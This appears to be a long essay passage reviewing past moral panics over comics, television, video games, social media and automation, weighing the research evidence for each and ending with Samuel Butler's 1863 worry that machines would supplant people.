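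Wertham's case notes became widely available to researchers in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches librarianship at the University of Illinois, compared them with his book. Her 2012 article, as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*, concludes that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* gives several examples:

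- A 13-year-old boy who had sexually abused another boy appears in the book as a devotee of Batman. In the notes he preferred Superman and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him.
- A 15-year-old called Carlisle told Wertham that one comic was instructive about burglary. In the book, his remarks seem to come from five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that he had also learned about robbery from films.
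- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy. He did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and could not read well. He also did not mention that he had never met her.

Tilley's findings make Wertham's case studies unusable as evidence. They do not show that comics were harmless, and Carlisle did say that a comic had taught him about burglary. But even accurate notes about delinquents could not have shown how comics affected the millions of other children who read them.

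### The hearings and the Comics Code

Reviewers did not know any of this in 1954. The *New York Times* praised the book, and the National Education Association chose it as book of the year. That spring, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held three days of hearings on comics in New York. Wertham testified, "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry." *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) also describes calmer testimony from the psychiatrist Lauretta Bender, who had made Superman capes with her child patients and seen no injuries worse than bumps.

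The most famous exchange was between Senator Estes Kefauver and William Gaines, who published horror comics under the name EC. Kefauver presented a cover showing a woman's severed head, and the two men argued about whether the amount of blood was in good taste. Gaines came out of it badly, but the subcommittee was supposed to be investigating juvenile delinquency, not taste.

Most of the experts the subcommittee consulted thought comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, though some thought comics might encourage a child who was already inclined to delinquency. But in a Gallup poll that November, 70 per cent of members of the public said comics deserved part of the blame for teenage crime, and 24 per cent disagreed.

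In March 1955 the subcommittee reported that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of giving children so much crime and horror. It admitted that the research was limited and rejected government censorship, but it wanted publishers to remove everything that might do harm, without waiting for proof. Thierer warns against this precautionary approach, which in this case did considerable damage to guard against an uncertain harm.

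Most of the industry had already formed a new association in September 1954, and in October it adopted the Comics Code. An earlier code, from 1948, had failed so completely that some comics still carried its seal of approval after the reviewers had stopped reading them. The new code banned vampires, werewolves and torture, and it banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. It also required good to triumph over evil in every case and prohibited portraying policemen or judges in a way that invited disrespect.

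The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to enforce the code. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013) recounts his remark that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone involved in a case to blame a child's misdeeds on comics. He and five reviewers nevertheless inspected every page before publication. In the first few months they rejected 126 stories and had 5,656 drawings changed, most often to make women look less shapely.

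Wertham called the code a publicity stunt. He bought a throwing knife and a bullwhip through an advertisement in an approved comic and waved them at a hearing in New York. Murphy confirmed that children could order such things through a catalogue advertised in 47 comics, and he cancelled the advertisements. Wertham was plainly right about this danger, which was much easier to fix than the supposed effect of reading horror stories.

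By July 1955, thirteen states had banned or restricted the sale of crime, horror or sex comics. The number of titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to 300 in 1955, according to *Newsstand Period 1922*, which names the code as one of several causes. Television was another likely cause, since children were watching it instead of reading. A Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Graveyard* cites the writer David Hajdu's list of some 896 people who never worked in comics again. Gaines cancelled his horror titles and, in a farewell to their readers, looked forward to "an immediate drop" in juvenile crime. He joined the association when distributors refused to carry his other comics, and eventually survived by turning *Mad* into a magazine, which the code did not cover.

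The campaign against comics produced no discernible improvement in delinquency, according to a review of Hajdu's book in Shepherd Express. American juvenile courts handled more cases in 1960 than in 1955. This is an imperfect test, because there were also more teenagers by 1960, and delinquency might have risen further without the code. But if comics had been as harmful as Wertham thought, removing the worst of them should have made a visible difference.

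The comics scare is as close to a textbook moral panic as any technology panic discussed so far. It had a leading campaigner, a villain, wide public agreement and a claim that went far beyond the evidence. The restrictions outlasted the panic by decades. Nyberg dates the end of the ban on horror comics to 1971, and the last large publishers stopped using the Comics Code seal only in 2011.

### Television and aggression

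People had similar worries about television as about comics, but researchers studied television far more thoroughly. In *Television and the Child* (1958), the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues compared more than 900 British children who had television at home with the same number who did not, matching each viewer with a child of the same age, sex, intelligence and social class. In Norwich they also tested children before and after television arrived. The viewers were no more aggressive than the others, and television mostly replaced time spent on radio, cinema and comics. The study's design was much better than Preston's, though British children's programmes in the 1950s were mild.

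American officials were more worried. A government task force concluded at the end of the 1960s that violence on television was "one major contributory factor" in the country's violence. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, then sponsored 23 studies. In 1972 his committee found tentative signs that violent programmes made some children more aggressive, mainly those already inclined to aggression, and only in some circumstances. Ferguson (2018) observes that this was not what policymakers had wanted to hear. The committee's membership was also a problem, because the government had let the television networks veto proposed members, and they had rejected seven.

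One of the studies followed 211 boys for ten years. Those who preferred violent programmes at about age eight were more aggressive at eighteen, according to their classmates, with a correlation of 0.31. The study found no such link for girls. If the boys were split into halves by their preference for violent programmes, and again by how aggressive they were, a correlation of this size would put about 60 of every 100 boys with the stronger preference in the more aggressive half, compared with about 40 of every 100 with the weaker preference.

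In 1994 Haejung Paik and George Comstock combined 217 studies of television violence and also got an average of 0.31. But many of these were laboratory experiments in which aggression meant acts like hitting an inflatable doll or giving a stranger a supposed electric shock. The link with violent crime was much weaker. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which pushes the average up. Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn tried to correct for this in a 2009 analysis of several kinds of violent media, and got 0.08. In the example above, that would put about 53 heavier viewers and 47 lighter ones in the more aggressive half. Researchers still disagree about the correction and about whether such a small effect matters, and they have similar disagreements about newer media.

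Even a correlation from a ten-year study can mislead, because boys who choose violent programmes may differ in other ways from boys who don't. Studying the arrival of television avoids this problem, because families did not choose when the signal reached their town. Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied a Canadian town that got television in 1973 and two similar towns that already had it. Two years later, children in the first town were hitting and insulting each other more in the playground. This increase supports the fear, but the comparison from before television arrived counts against it. At that point, children in the first town were about as aggressive as the children who had grown up with television, who should already have been more aggressive if television had made them violent.

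Broadcast television reached the Atlantic island of St Helena in 1995. Researchers filmed young children in school playgrounds before and after it arrived and found no general increase in antisocial behaviour. However, the island is small and close-knit, so a bad influence might have less effect there than in a big city.

In the United States, the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television several years before others. Karen Hennigan and her colleagues reported in 1982 that television's arrival had no consistent effect on violent crime. It seemed to increase petty theft, which hardly anyone had predicted. This may be because poorer viewers saw so many things they could not afford.

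The epidemiologist Brandon Centerwall made the boldest claim, arguing in 1992 that television caused about half of American murders. Murder rates in the United States and Canada had roughly doubled within a generation of its arrival. But murder rates in France, Germany, Italy and Japan did not follow the same pattern after television arrived there. American violent crime then fell steeply during the 1990s, while children went on watching a great deal of television. This evidence contradicts Centerwall's claim, while the more modest fear that violent programmes make some children slightly more aggressive has weak support.

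### Television, attention and learning

Parents also worried that television would ruin children's concentration. In 2004 Dimitri Christakis and his colleagues reported that each extra hour of television American toddlers watched per day was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of attention problems at age seven. An increase of that size would raise a rate of 10 in 100 children to nearly 11. Six years later Michael Foster and Stephanie Watkins reanalysed the same data. They found the link only among toddlers who watched about seven hours a day or more, and even that disappeared once they allowed for family income and the mother's academic ability. The fear that ordinary viewing damages attention therefore has little support.

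The evidence on learning is better. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) compared the test scores of several hundred thousand pupils, using the fact that television reached American cities at different times. They estimated that an extra year of television before starting school raised later scores by about 0.02 of a standard deviation, which would move a child ranked in the middle of a group of 100 up by less than one place. The true effect may have been zero, but the results are hard to reconcile with serious harm. Children seemed to benefit most if their parents had little education or did not speak English at home.

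That result is about American television in the 1950s, and other programmes may have different effects. When cable brought commercial entertainment to Norway in the 1980s, boys with more years of exposure later did worse on intelligence tests and were less likely to finish school. The researchers suspected that light entertainment had replaced more demanding activities. Television may be too broad a category to judge as good or bad for children.

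Orben quotes a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* that warned doctors not to play down television's effects "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research". Doctors may reasonably give advice before the evidence is complete, but by 1989 researchers had studied television's effects for more than thirty years, and a large effect on ordinary children should have been easy to find.

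Researchers never properly tested the broadest fears, that television would weaken family life or leave people passive and lonely. Such effects are hard to measure, and a good test would compare viewers with similar people who had no television for many years. Those people soon became hard to find. When Wilbur Schramm and his colleagues were preparing *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961), they could not find a suitable American town where few children had seen television, so they had to go to Canada.

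## Video games and social media

In 1976 Gerald Driessen, a behavioural scientist at America's National Safety Council, objected to an arcade game called *Death Race* because video game players carry out violence, while television viewers only watch it. The player steered a car into running stick figures, which screamed and turned into crosses. The manufacturer, Exidy, said the figures were gremlins, but they looked like pedestrians. The Strong National Museum of Play's *Death Race and Video Game Violence* quotes a motoring club's safety consultant who called the game "sick, sick, sick". Kocurek, in *The Agony and the Exidy*, describes the reaction as the first American moral panic about video games and argues that the outrage helped sales. Exidy built only about 1,000 machines, but its president noticed that the company sold more as the controversy grew.

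On 9 November 1982 C. Everett Koop, the Surgeon General, gave a lecture in Pittsburgh on family violence. When someone asked whether video games led to violence, he said yes. He complained that in the games children liked, "everything is eliminate, kill, destroy". He also said players were tense and slept badly, much as Mary Preston had said of children who listened to radio thrillers. According to Multinational Monitor (1982), the head of Atari, which had about 70 per cent of the home market, said he was appalled, and Koop retracted his remarks the next day. The National Library of Medicine notes that he admitted there were no data to support them. In a later note on the lecture, *Family Violence* (1982), Koop recalled making many of the same comments to paediatricians two weeks earlier, without any fuss.

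By 1993 games could show much more graphic violence. In *Mortal Kombat*, the winner of a fight could pull off the loser's head with the spine still attached. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on 9 December. In the view of The Digital Antiquarian, the industry began to see itself as a mass medium in its own right that day. Lieberman threatened legislation, and in 1994 the industry set up a ratings board. Its ratings told parents what was in a game but, unlike the Comics Code, did not stop publishers from making it. Violent games therefore stayed on sale, and researchers could study what happened to children who kept playing them.

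The alarm returned in 1999 because the two students who carried out the Columbine school shooting had played the game *Doom*. But millions of other boys had played it too, so this was weak evidence that the game caused violence, just as Wertham's observation that delinquents read comics was weak evidence that comics caused delinquency.

In 2005 California banned the sale of violent games to children. The Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games are speech, so California needed strong evidence that they did harm, and its studies showed at best a small correlation. The psychologist Craig Anderson, whose research the state relied on, had acknowledged that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects. Scalia also made a version of the argument from past panics, listing earlier alarms about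 cheap novels, films, radio, comics and television. Justice Samuel Alito also thought the law was invalid, but because its wording was too vague. He objected that playing a realistic game might be very different from reading a book, and he was right that the court could not rule this out from history alone.

### Do violent games make players violent?

In a typical experiment, students play a violent or a non-violent game for about 15 minutes. They then compete against a supposed opponent to press a button quickly, and choose how loud a blast of noise the loser will hear. Researchers count a louder blast as more aggressive, but choosing a loud noise is very different from assault. The psychologist Malte Elson also found more than 150 ways of scoring the test in published papers, which gives researchers many chances to find an effect by luck.

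Anderson and colleagues (2010) combined 381 estimates from experiments and surveys of about 130,000 people. The average correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.19. In the studies they considered best, it was about 0.15 after adjusting for other differences between players, such as sex. Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn replied that the analysis included poor measures of aggression and too many unpublished studies from sympathetic researchers. In 2015 Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and got a correlation of 0.06. His critics objected that he had used figures adjusted for other variables, which can remove part of a real effect. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues (2017) reanalysed Anderson's data and found signs that journals had favoured experiments with positive results. Correcting for this made the estimated effects in experiments much smaller but made little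 difference to the survey results.

Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that followed young people over time, with more than 17,000 participants in total. Among children who started out equally aggressive, playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with an effect of about 0.11, or 0.08 after allowing for everything else the studies had measured. This comparison accounts for the possibility that aggressive children choose violent games, but, as in the long-term television study, something the researchers did not measure, such as trouble at home, could still increase both violent gaming and aggression.

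Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) preregistered their study, committing to a method before seeing the results, to avoid choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. They asked about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had played, used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were, and had parents describe their children's behaviour. Teenagers who played violent games were no more aggressive than the others. The study is limited because it covered a single period and parents don't see everything their children do.

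In 2020 the American Psychological Association stated that violent games had a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there was not enough evidence to blame the games for violent behaviour. Arrests of young Americans for violent crime fell by more than three-quarters between 1994 and 2020, while games became more realistic and more popular. Many things affect crime, but a large effect from games should have been hard to miss. The fear that games produce killers has therefore lost most of its support, though some games may make children slightly more aggressive. A separate worry, that some people cannot stop playing, has gained more acceptance, and the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its list of diseases in 2019.

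### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Much of this dispute is about whether a correlation of around 0.1 matters. It is about as weak as the corrected figure for violent media in general, with the same split of roughly 53 to 47 between heavier and lighter players. That is too weak to predict which children are aggressive.

Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of variation it explains. If the correlation between gaming and aggression is 0.1, differences in gaming would account for 1 per cent of the differences in aggression. Even an effect this small can produce many cases of a rare problem.

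Suppose that 2.3 per cent of children score high enough on some scale to need treatment, and that a new technology raises every child's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.9 per cent of children will now be above that threshold. The average score has hardly changed, but there are about a quarter more cases, or 60,000 extra among ten million children. Researchers who contributed to a Surgeon General's report on youth violence made a similar point about huge media audiences, according to California Healthline's *Satcher Report Links Media Violence to Kids’ Behavior*.

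This calculation is valid only if the technology causes the whole increase. If a small correlation comes from an unmeasured difference between children, the technology adds no cases, however many children there are. Small correlations are also the easiest to produce by accident, because a slight flaw in a study is enough.

### The case against social media

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015, smartphones led children to spend their time on screens instead of playing with friends. He says this makes children sleep less and spend less time with other people, fragments their attention and gets some of them addicted. Among American girls aged 12 to 17, the share who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12 per cent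 in 2010 to about 29 per cent in 2021. Haidt points to similar rises in other English-speaking countries, and to British data in which girls who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who did not use it.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Young people who are already unhappy may use social media more, which would produce Haidt's pattern even if social media did them no harm. She also suggested other causes, including hardship after the 2008 financial crisis. Haidt answered that teenagers' mental health kept getting worse as the American economy recovered. Better screening for depression probably accounts for part of the rise in diagnoses, but it cannot explain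 the rise in suicides among young Americans.

The most quoted figure in the dispute comes from Amy Orben and Przybylski (2019), who found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. They used three large surveys with 355,358 participants. Researchers can reasonably analyse such surveys in thousands of ways, depending on which questions they use to measure wellbeing and which other factors they account for. Orben and Przybylski ran as many of these analyses as they could. Teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower wellbeing, but wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing, and eating potatoes had one nearly as strong.

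A share of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Przybylski and Orben conclude from this that technology has little influence on most teenagers and that politicians should worry more about other things. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that the figure averages boys with girls, and social media with television and other screen use. They find a correlation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 for girls and social media alone. Even a correlation of that size is compatible with Haidt's threefold difference in depression, because he compares girls at opposite ends of the scale and most girls fall in between.

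Haidt has a further objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the correlation. If all of a girl's friends are on their phones, she may be lonely whether or not she has one, and surveys that compare users with non-users would miss this harm because it affects both. Similarly, if every house in a town had equally bad lead pipes, the pipes might poison everyone but would explain none of the differences in health between neighbours. This objection is a good reason not to treat 0.4 per cent as the upper limit of technology's effect, but it is not evidence of harm, since a harmless technology that everyone used would also explain none of the differences.

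Researchers can look for effects on whole groups by studying the arrival of a platform, as they did with television. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 of a standard deviation after Facebook reached their college. This supports Haidt, although the students were adults and used a much simpler version of Facebook. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread with wellbeing in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm, but national averages could easily hide harm to a smaller group, such as young girls.

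The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Haidt thinks keeping children off social media until 16 would do little harm, so he sees waiting for proof as the greater risk. Odgers worries that wrongly blaming social media will distract from the real causes of mental illness. A ban would also hurt young people who find friends online that they cannot find at home.

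### Asking people to stop

Experiments can show whether giving up social media makes people feel better. In a study published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate an account before the 2020 American election, some for six weeks and others for one. Compared with those who left for one week, people who left Facebook for six weeks felt better by 0.06 of a standard deviation, and people who left Instagram for six weeks by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up by about two places. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, about 0.11, which fits Haidt's view that young women are especially vulnerable.

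Smaller studies have reported more dramatic results. Elombe Calvert and colleagues (2025) found that depression scores fell by about a quarter among roughly 300 young adults who gave up social media for a week. But the participants chose to give it up, there was no comparison group that kept using it as usual, and people who expect a break to help often feel better for that reason alone.

Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, when people may still be missing their phones, and that longer ones tended to show a benefit from cutting back. The large experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that the benefit is real but small, at least for adults whose friends stay online. Experiments on adults cannot show how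 years of use affect an 11-year-old, or what would happen if a whole class stopped together.

### Australia's ban

Australia began a much larger test on 10 December 2025, when a law took effect requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to the regulator's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

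Most children could easily get round Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found little change, with more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still using restricted platforms. Xinhua reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) that 15 to 19 per cent of the adolescents said they had used a fake account. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars.

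Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing. So few had stopped using social media that the survey could hardly have found anything else, even if stopping was good for them. The result is therefore weak evidence that social media was harmless, though opponents of the ban may cite it as such. If giving up social media improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 of a standard deviation, which is more than the experiments on adults found, and 4.4 children in 100 gave it up, the average would rise by less than 0.01 of a standard deviation. That is far too little to detect in a follow-up survey of about 1,000 parents and children.

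Two other results are more informative. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. Haidt expects a ban to help partly by easing this pressure. But the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, so the ban may have made some children's use harder to supervise. The eSafety Commissioner plans further surveys over two years, which will test the ban better if the platforms start enforcing the rules.

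### Social media in court

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Google's YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent in the first such case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM, testified that she was hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that by 13 she had become depressed and harmed herself. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury awarded her $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

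Thousands of similar suits are pending, and families have brought others over AI chatbots, but no other Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled with him. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next trial ended in November, when the last defendant settled. Meta had agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Settlements are poor evidence about what social media does to teenagers, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

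The Los Angeles verdict is evidence about one person. The jurors found by ten votes to two that the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming KGM, as Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* reports. They heard far more about her life than any survey would record. But nobody could observe how she would have turned out without Instagram, and the verdict does not show how many other teenagers have had the same experience.

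After a jury had fined Meta $375 million for misleading users, a New Mexico judge ruled in August that the company's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state. Ward used a 2023 survey and earlier research to estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. This group made up 21 per cent of everyone that age with a mental health problem.

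Ward's two figures imply that about 48 per cent of young people in the state had a mental health problem, and that about 38 per cent would have had one without social media. If mental health follows a bell curve, this difference means social media worsened the average child's mental health by about a quarter of a standard deviation, several times the benefit that Allcott and colleagues found when adults gave up Facebook. Ward could be right, because years of use may harm children more than six weeks off Facebook helps adults. But his estimate depends on having accounted for every important difference between heavier and lighter users, and he can hardly be sure of that from one survey.

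Meta's experts testified that scientific studies had not definitively shown that social media causes mental illness. The judge found their approach too restrictive, noted that none of them regularly treated patients, and gave weight to a psychiatrist who had seen a growing number of troubled children who used social media. Doctors can describe their patients' suffering better than any survey, but they rarely see the children who use Instagram and are fine, just as Wertham rarely saw the children who read comics and were fine.

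Under New Mexico law, a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm if it contributes and is a significant link. Science and law can therefore reach different answers without either being mistaken, since a court has to decide the case in front of it while researchers can wait for better data. The legal questions also differed from those in *Brown*, because California was trying to restrict speech, whereas the 2026 plaintiffs mostly attacked design features such as endless scrolling. Meta's defeats and the games industry's victory do not by themselves show that Instagram is worse than *Mortal Kombat*. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns Meta's critics to think about what they are applauding.

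The trials have also made internal documents public, which may be more useful evidence than the verdicts. In 2022 Meta's own researchers estimated that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2019 document recorded that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, belonged to teenagers. State investigators testified that they receive dozens of reports a month of "sextortion" on Instagram, in which someone threatens to publish a child's intimate pictures. The harm to these children is evident without correlational studies, so some of the alarm would be justified even if researchers showed that social media has almost no effect on average wellbeing.

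### If this alarm is right

Pessimists Archive's *When the Surgeon General Warned About Pac-Man* compares Koop's remarks with a 2024 article in which a later Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for warning labels on social media. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both men spoke before anyone had shown that the technology caused the harm. Koop expected evidence to support him, but most of the evidence that followed contradicted him. The evidence on social media is still incomplete and is more mixed. If it ends up supporting Murthy, people who used the 1982 precedent to dismiss his warning will have been confidently wrong about a technology that most teenagers use.

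If the alarm about social media proved true, the critics of comics would still have been wrong, and people would still have reason to be sceptical at first of a new warning about a children's pastime. But there have been only a handful of big media panics, so a single exception would matter a good deal. If the fears about radio, comics, television and games were all mostly wrong, the record of false alarms would fall from four out of four to four out of five, and anyone who had treated the pattern as close to a law would have to stop doing so.

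In 1941, Preston compared children who listened to radio thrillers to alcoholics, and Orben notes that researchers now compare social media to drugs. If the comparison was silly then and is roughly right for some teenagers today, people could not have judged from the tone of the warnings which one was justified. They would have had to study what each technology did to children. Orben describes a cycle in which researchers start almost from scratch with each new technology, so those answers tend to come late.

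The most likely outcome may be that social media does little to most teenagers and serious harm to a minority, in which case both "false alarm" and "true alarm" would be misleading labels. Either way, the history of earlier panics was most useful when Instagram was new and nobody had studied it. Now that there are experiments, surveys and internal documents to examine, past fears about radio should count for very little.

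## Automation, computers and thinking machines

The closest precedents for fears of AI are earlier alarms about automation and thinking machines, because some of them were about AI itself. Some people predicted that machines would put huge numbers of people permanently out of work, which we can check against employment figures. Others predicted that machines would escape human control, and it is harder to say whether they were wrong or early.

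### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. People now use the name for anyone who dislikes new technology, but most Luddites had narrower complaints, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015). In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers were mainly angry about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been a convenient target in disputes with employers. Only in Yorkshire did well-organised wool-croppers, who finished cloth by hand, clearly set out to slow mechanisation. The government suppressed the protests with troops and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

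Some economists shared the croppers' worry. In 1821 David Ricardo announced that he had changed his mind about machinery and now thought it was often "very injurious" to labourers, though he still expected workers to benefit in the long run.

Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that machines caused large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Early machines could do only a few kinds of work, and factories needed mechanics to repair them and supervisors to run them. Inventors also created new products, which led to industries that economists of the time had not foreseen. Workers complained more about long hours in dangerous factories than about having no work.

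But some workers lost a great deal. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Their pay fell from about 20 shillings a week around 1805 to about 6 shillings in the early 1830s, while prices fell much less. The power loom was one cause, but too many people had also taken up weaving, and much of the fall in pay came before 1820, when Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms.

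Other workers did not gain much either. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that real wages in England rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 per cent a year. Wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but these jobs did little to help older weavers.

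### Keynes and the Depression

Economists largely dropped the question in the late nineteenth century, as living standards rose, and returned to it during the mass unemployment of the 1930s. In 1935 Ewan Clague, an American labour economist, expected machines to keep displacing people faster than employers could reabsorb them. He added that age and death would eventually eliminate the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines.

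American unemployment fell from about 25 per cent in 1933 to just over 1 per cent in 1944, even though factories kept their machines. By then the government had spent enormous sums on the war and the armed forces had taken millions of workers, so Lonigan was probably right that machines were not the main problem.

John Maynard Keynes, the most famous writer on technological unemployment, was optimistic about it. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he argued that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He called the result "growing-pains" and expected it to pass. He thought that within a century people would be rich enough to work about fifteen hours a week, and that their real problem would be what to do with their free time.

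This was a reasonable guess in 1930. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6, and at that rate it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. It is still around 40. Keynes's guess looks better over a longer period, because yearly hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell by half between 1870 and 1998. He was right that people would take some of the gains from technology as leisure, but he overestimated how much.

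### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of American intellectuals sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The 34 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Modern Age reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had covered the memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The signers argued that cybernated factories would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very few workers. Because most people would then be unable to earn a living, they said, the government should guarantee everyone an income.

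Another signer, the socialist writer Michael Harrington, wrote in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that American output per hour of work had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947, but by 3.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1963. He added that in 1964 ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 men had made ten years earlier. Three years is too short a period to establish a trend, especially as it included a recovery from recession, when output per worker usually rises quickly. Faster productivity growth also does not reduce the total number of jobs if people buy correspondingly more.

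*Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) describes a dispute between "expansionists", who blamed unemployment on weak demand, and "structuralists", who blamed automation. Unions wanted protection whichever side was right. The main union federation campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, and Walter Reuther, the car workers' leader, sought a guaranteed annual wage so that employers would gain less by replacing people.

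Some sceptics doubted that computers would spread widely. An article in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries, which found no likelihood that 16 of them would use computers in the coming decade. All 16 eventually did. The article was right to doubt that machines would soon run all of manufacturing with a handful of workers, but people who expected work to survive because computers would not spread were wrong about the reason.

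Congress set up a national commission on automation in 1964. Its 14 members included Reuther, the IBM chairman Thomas Watson Jr. and the sociologist Daniel Bell. In an exchange of letters with Keyserling, Bell accused one writer on cybernation of spreading an "apocalyptic vision". The commission reported in February 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work itself, and that unemployment had stayed high mainly because demand had grown too slowly. It still recommended a minimum income for poor families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

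Unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, after a tax cut and a rise in military spending. The signers' central prediction failed, at least for their own time. As in the Industrial Revolution, some workers still suffered. American soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and about 134,000 in 1965, partly because of machines and partly because customers switched to oil and gas.

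This record is good evidence that saving labour need not cause lasting mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about AI, because displaced workers used to move into work that machines could not do. Mokyr and colleagues note that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or reason. They found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, although they remained sceptical of the most extreme forecasts. According to Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now*, the economist Larry Summers also began to wonder whether the people economists used to call stupid on this subject might have been right. Employment data will have to settle the question, but so far economists disagree about what the data show.

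### Butler and Turing

The fear that machines would take control is older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under a pseudonym. He had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and he argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

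It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this prediction. *Mocking AI Panic* presents him as ridiculing opponents of the machine age. But *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) shows that he kept returning to the subject and changing his mind. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body that would improve the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines are more like parasites, since people spend their lives helping them to breed better. He said only that his prediction would come true "in the course of ages", so it cannot yet be proved wrong.

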